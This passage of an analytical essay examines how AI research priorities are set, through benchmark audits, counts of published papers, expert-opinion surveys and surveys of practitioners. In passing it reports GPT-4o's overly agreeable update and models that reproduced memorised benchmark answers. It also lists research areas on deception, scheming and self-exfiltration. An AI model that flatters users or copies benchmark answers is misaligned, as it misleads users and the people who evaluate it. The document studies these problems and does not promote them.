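Some models could do better than the limit implies because they had been trained on the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It advised other developers to stop too and to use the newer SWE-bench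 Pro instead.

SWE-bench Pro went through the cycle even faster. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one, judging 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation. The true share may be higher, because the engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

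The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already stopped using SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### Who compares the task with the work

The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench in 2024 checked whether each task was clear and whether its tests were fair. Later audits checked much the same things in more detail, and all of these checks concerned scoring. A benchmark with flawless tests could still leave out most of a programmer's job, but OpenAI's accounts don't mention anyone asking working programmers how much of their time they spend on problems like these.

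One strength of SWE-bench is that its tasks came from real work. But its builders used public Python projects, where the reports, code and tests were easy to collect, and nobody had chosen those projects to represent programming in general. OpenAI also notes that people wrote this material to collaborate, often through long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. A test scored by a computer can include little of those exchanges, so SWE-bench mostly leaves out the work of finding out what the user wants, even if that is a programmer's main difficulty.

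A survey of practice would be most useful before anyone collects the tasks for a benchmark. It could cover which kinds of work take up programmers' time, or how teams that build AI agents evaluate them. Once several groups have published scores, they have little reason to reconsider the tasks, because scores on a new task could not be compared with the old ones. Reviewers have little reason to question the tasks either, since the paper they are reviewing uses the accepted test.

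OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write for testing models. It also mentions GDPVal, a benchmark for which domain experts write the tasks in private and trained reviewers do the grading. Such benchmarks involve practitioners from the start, but experts draw on the work they happen to know when they write questions, and a collection of these questions does not show how common each kind of work is.

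The SWE-bench example only weakly supports critics' case for more surveys, though. Bad tests and leaked answers ended the use of SWE-bench Verified, and a survey of practice would have detected neither. Better engineering of the benchmark might have fixed both without more research into how programmers work.

### Datasets and reviewers

Researchers also give most of their attention to a few benchmarks. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* compared how different machine-learning research communities used datasets between 2015 and 2020, and found that papers concentrated on fewer and fewer of them. In a later summary, Koch (2023) gives the study's size as 43,140 AI papers published in those years.

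The data stop two years before ChatGPT, so they describe past practice. They also don't show whether the concentration did any harm. Researchers might crowd onto a dataset because it represents the problem well or because everyone else already uses it, and a count of papers looks the same in both cases.

The reasons researchers give in their papers partly show how they choose problems. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They labelled more than 3,500 sentences from the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions with the qualities presented as desirable. They started with labels for a few ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, and added new ones as they read.

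Birhane and colleagues found that performance appeared as a value in 96% of the influential papers they studied, generalization (working on new data) in 89%, building on past work in 88% and novelty in 77%. In the same set, 68% of papers mentioned no societal need, only 4% made a rigorous attempt to connect the research to one, and only two papers raised possible negative effects. The team chose conference papers partly because their authors have to persuade reviewers, so the text shows what authors expect reviewers to like. The results are decent evidence of what it took to succeed at those conferences, but weaker evidence about the typical paper, because the team deliberately studied influential ones.

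The labels involved some judgement. Two people who labelled the same paper agreed only moderately on its values, by the usual statistical measure, but the team agreed much more closely on which values were most common overall.

The 68% figure has limited bearing on the dispute about practice, because a societal need is different from a practitioner's need. A method that halves the cost of training a model would please many engineers even if the paper never mentioned society, and 84% of the papers presented efficiency as a virtue. Finding out whether authors knew what practitioners needed would require asking them where they got their research problems.

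More recently, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extended this kind of analysis to other parts of computer science. It looked for changes over time, but left for later work whether particular values are associated with citations or funding sources. Automatic labelling allows a much larger sample, but when the earlier team tried keyword searches and simple classifiers, they found that these methods missed new values and favoured those that are easy to spot. Abstracts also give authors less room than introductions to explain why they chose a problem.

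### Computing power and employers

Researchers can only choose problems they have the means to study. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* identifies data, computing power and skilled people as three inputs to modern AI research, and finds that a few companies have better access to all of them. A university group that cannot afford to train a very large model may study a smaller one instead, or test a finished model from outside, and its agenda will reflect that limit, whatever its members think is most important.

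The standard figures on industry's influence in AI research are also historical. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who tracked where new researchers went to work, who built the largest models and who held the top scores on 20 benchmarks. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with a company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

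Companies' lead was much greater in building models than in writing papers. They built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Companies, alone or with universities, had the top benchmark result 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. The benchmark cycle probably adds to this advantage. If reviewers want high scores and high scores need a lot of computing, groups without the computers have to look for other kinds of problem.

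Articles involving private companies also received about twice as many citations as others, according to earlier research cited in *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). This could mean that the work is better, that other researchers depend on the companies' models, or that papers with famous names on them get read more.

This weakens the critics' case somewhat, because if most new researchers work for companies that sell AI, many of them are close to practice already and may have less need of a survey. Ahmed and his co-authors point out that the line between basic and applied research is unusually faint in AI. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and companies used it in products almost immediately. But company researchers know mainly the teams they have worked in, and their employers have commercial reasons for taking up some problems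 and leaving others. A hospital or a small software firm that uses a company's model may have quite different difficulties from the company's own teams.

Few studies have asked machine-learning researchers how they came to work on their problems. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) draws on interviews with 12 researchers in universities and companies about why they had stayed in academia or left it, and how academia and industry affect each other. One compared the popularity of neural networks to finding a hammer and hitting everything with it, although "most things are not nails". The study relied on interviewees to suggest further interviewees, and Work stresses that they do not represent the field. Still, the remark suggests that researchers also choose problems by starting with a method that works and looking for somewhere to apply it.

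### What the leading institutions publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed recent measurement. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The study classes 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research.

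Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, through a search for terms such as "language model" and "transformer". OpenAlex contains no papers from Anthropic, so the team collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites as well. It then kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "risk", "bias" or "testing". An OpenAI language model read the titles and abstracts, removed papers that were not really about safety or reliability, and assigned each remaining paper to one of eight categories:

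- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- risks after deployment
- ethics and bias
- safety of AI agents
- interpretability
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

Strauss and colleagues report no comparison of the model's labels with those of human readers, so nobody can say how often it was wrong.

Papers often have authors at several institutions, so the team divided each paper among the institutions in proportion to how many of its authors each had. By this count, the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. Safety and reliability made up about 12% of the universities' output and 16% of the companies'. Company papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers.

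Within safety and reliability research, the companies increasingly focused on alignment and on testing, mostly before release. They published little on the safety of AI agents, on policy or on risks after deployment. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias.

To look for gaps, the team also searched all the generative-AI papers for words connected with risky uses and particular kinds of harm. The table gives the number of papers in each area, adjusted for authorship, and the share that also counted as safety and reliability research.

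| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share classed as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Together, these areas account for 217 university papers and 67 company papers, or 6% and 4% of each group's total. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots, although people had already sued Character.ai over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which many services use to keep harmful material away from users.

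The 4% is a share of all 1,527 company papers on generative AI, only about 255 of which concerned safety or reliability. AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a post about the study by its own team, wrongly says that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs stop before deployment. That 96% includes a great deal of research that is not safety work.

The 4% also doesn't really measure research on deployed systems, because it depends on keywords. The medical search used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper about diagnosing patients that contained none of them. The accuracy search used "hallucinations", meaning false statements by a model, so it would include a laboratory test of hallucination that involved no real users. The figure could therefore be too low or too high, and it is hard to say which error is bigger.

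A footnote gives a more direct estimate, for which the team asked two AI models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which of the papers on testing and evaluation dealt substantively with what happens after deployment, such as studies of users or live monitoring. The estimated share ranged from about 15% to 35% and differed little between companies and universities. Both models left many papers unclassified, and Claude put most of those in the pre-deployment group only after further prompting. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the imbalance, at least in testing, is much less extreme than the 4% figure implies, and that universities share it.

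Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *IEEE Access* in 2026. Its abstract gives the same counts for the same period, so the newer version does not cover research from the past year and a half. In the abstract, they describe the 1,178 papers as "AI risk and reliability" research and say that interest in deployment problems has waned because commercial pressures and worries about existential risk have taken precedence. The 2025 abstract quoted above lacks this explanation, but they had already given it in the abstract of an April 2025 working paper.

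The counts cannot establish that explanation, because the study's definition of alignment includes making systems functional and helpful. A paper on getting a chatbot to follow instructions counts as alignment even if its authors only wanted a better product. John Wentworth, who thinks most alignment researchers avoid the problems on which human survival depends, could see the same growth in alignment papers as support for his complaint.

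### Whether few papers mean little research

Companies can study their deployed systems without publishing anything. Suppose a company runs 100 studies of its models before release and 100 more after. It publishes 60 of the pre-release studies but only 5 of the deployment studies, withholding the rest because they contain customers' data or might help somebody sue. An outsider would find 65 papers, 8% of them about deployment, and could easily conclude that the company neglects deployment, even though half its studies were about it.

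Strauss and colleagues argue that AI companies hold detailed records of how people use their systems and have legal and commercial reasons to keep them private. They also acknowledge that companies revise models in response to users' experience. Google DeepMind published far less in 2024 than in 2023, possibly to keep findings from competitors. Their study left out system cards, the documents companies publish about a new model's testing and risks, so it missed some of what companies disclose.

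On the other hand, some of the neglect is real. In April 2025, after OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, users complained that it agreed with them too readily. In a review of the episode quoted by the AI Disclosures Project, OpenAI admitted that it had no specific deployment evaluations for this behaviour. The company was researching related issues, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of its release process. A count of papers could not have revealed this, and even a complete list of OpenAI's research projects might have misled readers, because it would have included research that the release team was not using.

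The low counts are good evidence that the public knows little about deployed systems, but they are a poor guide to what companies study. The lack of public knowledge may be reason enough for researchers outside the companies to work on the subject, since they cannot build on results they never see. Finding out what companies have failed to study requires asking the people who work there or examining internal records.

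## What surveys of expert opinion contribute

When funders and safety groups question people in the field, they often ask for opinions instead of asking what those people do at work. This matters because an engineer may sincerely rate monitoring as vital while her team monitors nothing.

### Ranking 105 research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to turn such opinions directly into funding priorities. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They started from recent literature, especially a 2024 overview of open problems in the safety of language models, and revised the list after talking to about 15 experts. They excluded governance and social questions.

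Respondents picked the broad categories they knew and rated the areas within them, using a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance rating was their agreement that solving an area's core problems, and putting the solutions into use, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability rating was their agreement that about $10 million of extra, targeted money over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team then multiplied the two averages:

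promise = mean importance × mean tractability

The highest possible score is 25. The team invited 515 researchers, and 53 of them rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. The paper gives the response rate as 10.6%, though 53 out of 515 is 10.3%. Respondents made 546 assessments altogether, or about five per area. These areas came top, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
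|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
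| Testing for hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

One more answer could have changed which area ranked first. Three people rated the importance of predicting new abilities, and all of them chose 5. At least one other person rated its tractability but not its importance. If that person had rated its importance 3, the neutral option, the mean importance would have been (5 + 5 + 5 + 3) / 4 = 4.50, and the promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to 4.50 × 4.25 = 19.13, level with fifth place.

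Scores based on more ratings are steadier. Work on detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured came sixth, with a score of 18.59 from sixteen raters. One extra importance rating of 3 would lower that score only to 18.25, but the scores are so close together that the area would still drop to eighth. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional.

Multiplying the averages also treats the answers as quantities, although somebody who gives one area a 5 and another a 1 hasn't said that the first matters five times as much. The ranking also depends on how the team numbered the answers. Research on how language models reason scored 5.00 × 3.50 = 17.50, just ahead of research on evaluation methods, at 4.14 × 4.20 = 17.40. If the team had numbered the same answers from 0 to 4, the scores would have been 4.00 × 2.50 = 10.00 and 3.14 × 3.20, or about 10.05, and the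 two areas would have swapped places.

The team mainly invited researchers who were first authors on papers it had cited as examples of the 105 areas, and encouraged them to rate only the areas they knew. This was a sensible way to get informed answers, but it probably means that many respondents were judging the importance of their own subject. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how much this raised the scores. It can't have raised all of them, since research on the mathematics of how training finds a good model averaged only 2.00 for importance and 2.33 for tractability. Different people rated different areas, so a high ranking could also reflect a generous group of raters. Engineers who maintain deployed systems but don't publish were also unlikely to be invited.

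Another 29 areas received too few ratings for a score, even after the team contacted 45 more experts in categories with few responses. These 29 include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. A funder would therefore be wrong to read their absence as a low ranking.

O'Brien and colleagues say that their published list of the 15 most promising areas includes only those averaging at least 4 on both measures, but two of the 15 fall short on tractability: safety in interactions between several AI agents (3.86) and research on how language models reason (3.50). Exactly 15 areas meet the rule, so applying it would have replaced those two with research on accommodating several value systems at once and research on transparency and communication protocols.

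The reasoning area also appears in a separate list, of areas that respondents rated as important but less tractable:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and securing their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain for hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 | 3.50 |
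| Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere or leaking its contents | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Protecting a model's weights (the numbers it learned) and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Running models in isolated, tamper-proof computing environments | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting altered models or poisoned training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones, step by step | 4.00 | 3.22 |

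The paper's summary describes such areas as not tractable with $10 million over two years, which is too strong, because most of the average ratings are at or slightly above neutral. A low rating is also ambiguous, since the respondent may think that the problem needs $100 million, that it needs ten years, or that nobody knows how to solve it. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that these areas probably need larger and longer programmes. This is plausible for security engineering, but they did not ask respondents what a larger sum would achieve.

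The security ratings also depend on what AI companies currently do. Research on access control would reduce risk more if companies control access badly now than if they do it well. The people who run a company's access controls could describe them, whereas an outside expert rating the research has to guess what the controls are as well as judge the danger.

The survey is more useful where more people gave ratings and broadly agreed, as they did on monitoring AI agents and on evaluation methods. It also shows where a funder should look harder before deciding. Twelve people rated work on AI designs that could be proved safe, and the averages were middling, at 3.92 and 3.33, but the ratings varied so widely that many must have been near the ends of the scale. Subjects close to MIRI's old programme, which had ten or eleven raters each, ranked low. Decision theory came 53rd of the 76 ranked areas,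 and embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, came 59th. The two-year limit counts against such work, though, since its supporters never promised quick results.

One part of the questionnaire came close to asking about practice, by letting respondents describe the main obstacles to progress in their area. Of the 31 who prioritised work on anticipating dangerous abilities, five said the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. These answers are first-hand evidence about the work of safety researchers, but they provide little information about the companies that would use the researchers' results.

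### How wording shapes the answers

O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate a list of research directions, and respondents suggested 16 that were missing from it. The results might have been quite different if the team had asked an open question instead, judging by two much larger surveys of AI researchers.

AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, explains in its *FAQ* the methods of a survey that Katja Grace has led for it four times since 2016. For the 2023 edition, her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. The team asked how likely certain outcomes were, including human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. It randomly assigned people different versions of this last question, one of them limited to the next hundred years. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version.

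In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people reply in their own words. Of the 3,718 who did, 3% named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

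The surveys can differ without one of them being wrong. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the UCL team, answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". But the UCL team asked respondents for a single worry, so the survey could not count people who worry about extinction but worry more about something else.

Suppose that 100 researchers each put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5%. When asked for their main worry, 97 name a problem they think much more likely, such as fraud or misinformation, and three name extinction. A survey of probability estimates would then give a median of 5%, while a survey of main worries would give 3% for extinction. The two figures can differ because the first is a probability and the second is a share of respondents.

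The UCL survey contains a smaller example of the same effect. When O'Donovan and colleagues offered a list of possible harms to choose from, the use of data without consent was among the top three, but only 4.0% named privacy in the open question. Many researchers evidently consider the misuse of data a harm, but not the worst one.

The 3% figure for existential risk also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. It used 51 categories and counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) separately from existential risk. Because one answer could go into up to three categories, merging these two would give between 4% and 7%, and the upper figure is about the same as for jobs. The 3% is also less remarkable than it sounds because even the most common worry drew barely a tenth of respondents.

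The results are compatible but puzzling. Most people would consider a real 5% chance of human extinction far worse than misinformation, so someone who believed in it might be expected to mention it first. People may worry more about harms they can already see. Or some may write 5% when they mean something closer to 0.01%, a possibility AI Impacts includes in its list of common criticisms. Asking the same people both questions would have been the obvious way to find out, but neither survey did so.

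Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the survey emphasised baseless speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. He added that the scenarios did not make clear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist, and that such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He objected to questions based on the assumption that somebody will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, and he doubted that most respondents were analysing the risks carefully.

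Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask. In the FAQ she adds that people often used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried, which, if true, would have been a strong reason for the public to relax. The survey showed that the claim was false. She doesn't present the figures as reliable forecasts, but argues that every policy on AI already rests on somebody's guess about the future.

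Grace's defence works for the question of whether researchers are worried. Van Erven's objection is stronger for research agendas, because a probability without a mechanism doesn't show researchers which condition to remove. A median of 5%, for example, is compatible with dozens of different research programmes.

Interviewers can ask experts how AI might cause harm, and different answers call for different research. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, seven of the 17 experts accepted, to some degree, the story of an AI system with the wrong goals taking over, while two explicitly argued against it. Others described extreme inequality, or a loss of trust that brings down banks and courts.

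The two large surveys also differ in who answered. Grace gives her response rate as 15% and the UCL survey's as 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the UCL survey, but that counts everyone who started it. About 5.3% of those invited completed it, and the 4,260 responses analysed represent 4.3%. Grace's team paid respondents and did not mention risk in the invitation. It also checked whether enthusiasts had raised the result, and found the same 5% median among people who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence against one kind of bias, but it doesn't address another possible one. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the team had invited nobody through the main AI ethics conferences.

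When two surveys of expert opinion give different results, the difference may reflect a change in definitions rather than a change in opinion. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in autumn 2019 and found that 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 49% in Grace's 2016 survey. But they had updated the definition of safety to one few engineers would object to, making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions. They acknowledge that the new definition may explain the difference. They add that their sample, drawn from two leading conferences, may under-represent industry researchers who work on products, who are among the people a survey of practice would most need to reach.

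### What safety groups learned by asking

Safety researchers ran some of the smaller surveys to understand their own field. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Their company, AE Studio, recruited nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong and promised a $40 donation to charity for each eligible response. Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work. They generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment or covered the range of plausible approaches well.

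The survey also asked people to predict their colleagues' answers. They predicted well on research directions but badly on some other questions. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) within five years, but thought most of their colleagues did. They also wrongly expected colleagues to see work on safety as incompatible with work on making AI more capable. Such errors could affect an agenda, because a researcher might avoid a project for fear that colleagues would disapprove, when few would. Because these are mistakes about opinions, only a survey of opinion could have corrected them.

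Berg and colleagues warn against using respondents' preferences as an agenda, and say it would be invalid to conclude that theorists should all take up interpretability. They suspect people favour evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious, but they did not ask respondents for their reasons. John Wentworth makes a similar complaint about researchers who choose easy problems. AE Studio also has a stake in the results, because it pursues neglected approaches and takes the doubts about current research as support for them.

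The IAPS ratings agree with AE Studio's about evaluations and theory but are less favourable to interpretability. Testing and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th, while the analysis of features and circuits, which looks for the parts of a model that do particular jobs, ranked 60th and had the second-largest disagreement of any area. The agreement about evaluations has some value as evidence, though the two groups were probably not independent.

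In the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviews, nine of the 17 experts thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, and eight called it too insular. Their suggested remedies included closer ties with AI ethics, universities and the social sciences. These views from inside the field support part of the critics' case. Several respondents criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. Evan Hubinger defended its approach, arguing that there were no highly capable general models to experiment on when MIRI did much of its theoretical work. The experts' criticism may therefore be fair to the field as it is today without showing that MIRI was wrong to focus on theory earlier.

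Safety researchers have also asked machine-learning researchers why the two groups disagree. *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* (Grace, 2017) describes two questions from AI Impacts' first survey. Most of the 118 people who answered the first question thought that concern about AI risk came largely from misunderstandings of AI research. In answer to the second, 74 people described those misunderstandings in their own words.

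Grace thought the top three categories of reply expressed roughly the same view. In this view, AI systems looked impressive in a few examples but often failed on slight variations, they needed very well-specified problems, and nobody knew how to make them general. She tentatively concluded general AI was probably further away than she had thought. She also suspected that respondents had misread the disagreement by assuming that anyone worried about AI must expect general AI soon, when some people worry about dangers decades away.

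Her summary mixes observations with forecasts. Researchers who said that their systems failed on slight variations were describing something they had seen in their own work. When they said that general AI was very distant, they were making a forecast, and their experience gave them less of an advantage. Their description of the systems also became outdated quickly. In the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviews in 2023 and 2024, Alex Turner said that a few loosely worded instructions usually got a language model to do what he had in mind.

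In February and March 2022, an interviewer held longer conversations with 97 machine-learning researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. The interviewer presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the researchers called the argument valid.

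A common objection was that people will test AI systems, catch the problems and add safeguards before release. This is partly a belief about practice, so somebody could check how thoroughly teams test their models now and how often a bad result delays a release. The objection was too optimistic about OpenAI's overly agreeable GPT-4o update, but a single case can't show how common such lapses are or whether companies would test much more dangerous systems more carefully.

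Of the 55 interviewees who discussed whether they might work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of them said they would need to learn more, or would need incentives or a more specific research question. A funder could try to recruit such people by publishing better-defined problems. The share of interested people among all interviewees is probably lower, because the interviewer was less likely to ask those who had already rejected the arguments.

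The interviews also changed some of the opinions they were meant to record. Among participants who answered a follow-up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The counts from the transcripts are also rough, because one person assigned most of the labels and nobody checked all of them.

In the earlier interviews, the interviewer also asked participants how they had come to work on their topic. The answers could have shown how researchers choose problems, but the interviewer dropped the question from the standard list, and only 22 of the 97 participants answered it.

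## How a survey of practice is carried out

Surveys of practice avoid some of the problems of expert opinion because respondents describe their own work instead of predicting the future. They have other problems, most of which arise at a particular step: choosing a question, finding people who can answer it, interviewing some of them, writing a questionnaire, sorting the answers or reporting the results.

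Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, went through all of these steps between April and November 2025 to find out how organisations build AI agents for real use. An agent here is a language model that uses tools and memory to carry out a task in several steps. One agent in the study helps clinicians get insurance approval by looking up the patient's cover, reviewing whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifying risks, always in that order.

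The team published its interview outline and full questionnaire, so readers can compare each finding with the question that produced it, and several findings look different when they do.

### Choosing a question and finding people

Pan and colleagues wanted to know what agents are for, how developers build and evaluate them, and what gives developers the most trouble. Developers know these things about their own systems, or can at least estimate them reasonably well.

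The choice of topics limits what a survey can find. The interview outline had 11 topics, and interviewers covered the first five, then the next three, then the last three if time allowed. The tenth topic included the question of who would suffer from a safety or security failure. Some interviews lasted only half an hour, so if developers didn't mention this, a safety group could not conclude that they don't think about it. The group would need to run its own interviews with the tenth topic near the start.

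The next step is to find a sampling frame, a list of the population from which researchers can draw names at random. No list exists of every team that runs an agent, and companies often keep the design of their agents secret. Pan and colleagues therefore started with people they knew at large technology companies, then widened the search to other industries and kinds of organisation as they learned more. They also recruited at technical events, and checked that each person worked on the system first-hand.

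The questionnaire went out by open invitation through a conference and an online course at the University of California, Berkeley, a meetup for people who run agents, and LinkedIn, Discord and X. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so this survey, unlike Grace's, has no response rate.

### Interviews before a questionnaire

Researchers usually interview people first because they don't yet know which answers a questionnaire should offer. In one study, groups of two to five interviewers talked to each of 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes. The interviewers had no ties to the team's organisation, and they followed an outline but could pursue anything unexpected. At least three researchers then read each set of notes separately and labelled the patterns they saw, a procedure called open coding. They discussed disagreements and grouped the labels into themes.

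One theme was that teams deliberately limit what an agent can do alone. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything. One of those agents diagnoses faults in running software and proposes a plan, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. Interviews can reveal the restriction and the reason for it, but 20 interviews are a poor basis for estimating how common the restriction is.

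A questionnaire is better for that. The team wrote 47 questions, tried them on developers outside the study and revised them. One question was how many steps an agent can take before it needs input from its user, with answers ranging from "four or fewer" to no limit.

The questionnaire was open from 28 July to 29 October 2025, and the interviews overlapped with it and continued into November, so only the earlier interviews could have influenced its questions. The questionnaire had no question about whether a team trained its model further or used it as supplied, so the study's figure on this comes entirely from the interviews.

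Researchers can also take their answer options from published work. For *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (2020), Serban, van der Blom and colleagues collected 29 recommended practices, mostly from articles, company papers and blog posts. They interviewed five practitioners to check for omissions and redundant questions, then asked 313 people whether their teams followed the practices.

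This approach is quicker, and other researchers can use the same list later. But the list will probably miss a habit that nobody has written about, unless one of the five practitioners mentions it. The results can also be less informative than a reader needs. For example, continuous monitoring of deployed models ranked 12th of the 29 in adoption, but the rank does not show whether most teams did it. A safety group deciding whether to build a monitoring tool would also need a much more recent figure for the share of teams that do it.

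### Sorting the answers

Researchers must sort free-text answers into categories before counting them. Pan and colleagues asked respondents for keywords describing their agent's field. They used LOTUS, a tool that applies a language model to large amounts of text, to suggest categories such as healthcare. The final list had eight categories plus "other". Three people then labelled every answer independently, and a fourth decided the cases they could not agree on.

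The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average was 0.636. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.636 means they agreed about 82% of the time. This is respectable for answers that often fit several categories, such as finance and corporate services, but small differences between neighbouring categories are weak evidence.

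The team also had to decide which responses to keep, and it based its main findings on the 86 of 306 valid responses that described an agent in production or a pilot. Of the 220 respondents it excluded, 195 had not answered the question about what stage their system had reached, and about 25 had given another answer.

The survey received 306 responses in total, but none of the main findings is based on all of them. The 86 responses may come from fewer than 86 people, because respondents described one system at a time and the team invited them to fill in the form again for other systems.

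### The number behind each finding

Respondents could skip almost any question, so the number of answers shrinks again from one finding to the next. The study's summary gives percentages for steps, prompting and human evaluation in a single sentence and names reliability as the top challenge, but each of these four findings has a different number of answers behind it. The counts below are derived from the published percentages, and the last column gives the sampling error that a random sample of the same size would have.

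| Finding | Instrument | Count | Share | Error if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | Questionnaire | 41 of 60 | 68% | ±12 points |
| Team uses a ready-made model with written instructions | Interviews | 14 of 20 | 70% | ±20 points |
| Team uses human evaluation | Questionnaire | 23 of 31 | 74% | ±15 points |
| Team ranks core technical performance first | Questionnaire | 11 of 29 | 38% | ±18 points |

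The 68% figure on steps matches its survey question fairly closely. Respondents chose "four or fewer" in 47% of cases and "ten or fewer" in the rest of the 68%. The question was about input from a user, which could be another program, but this makes little difference because about 93% of the deployed agents served people.

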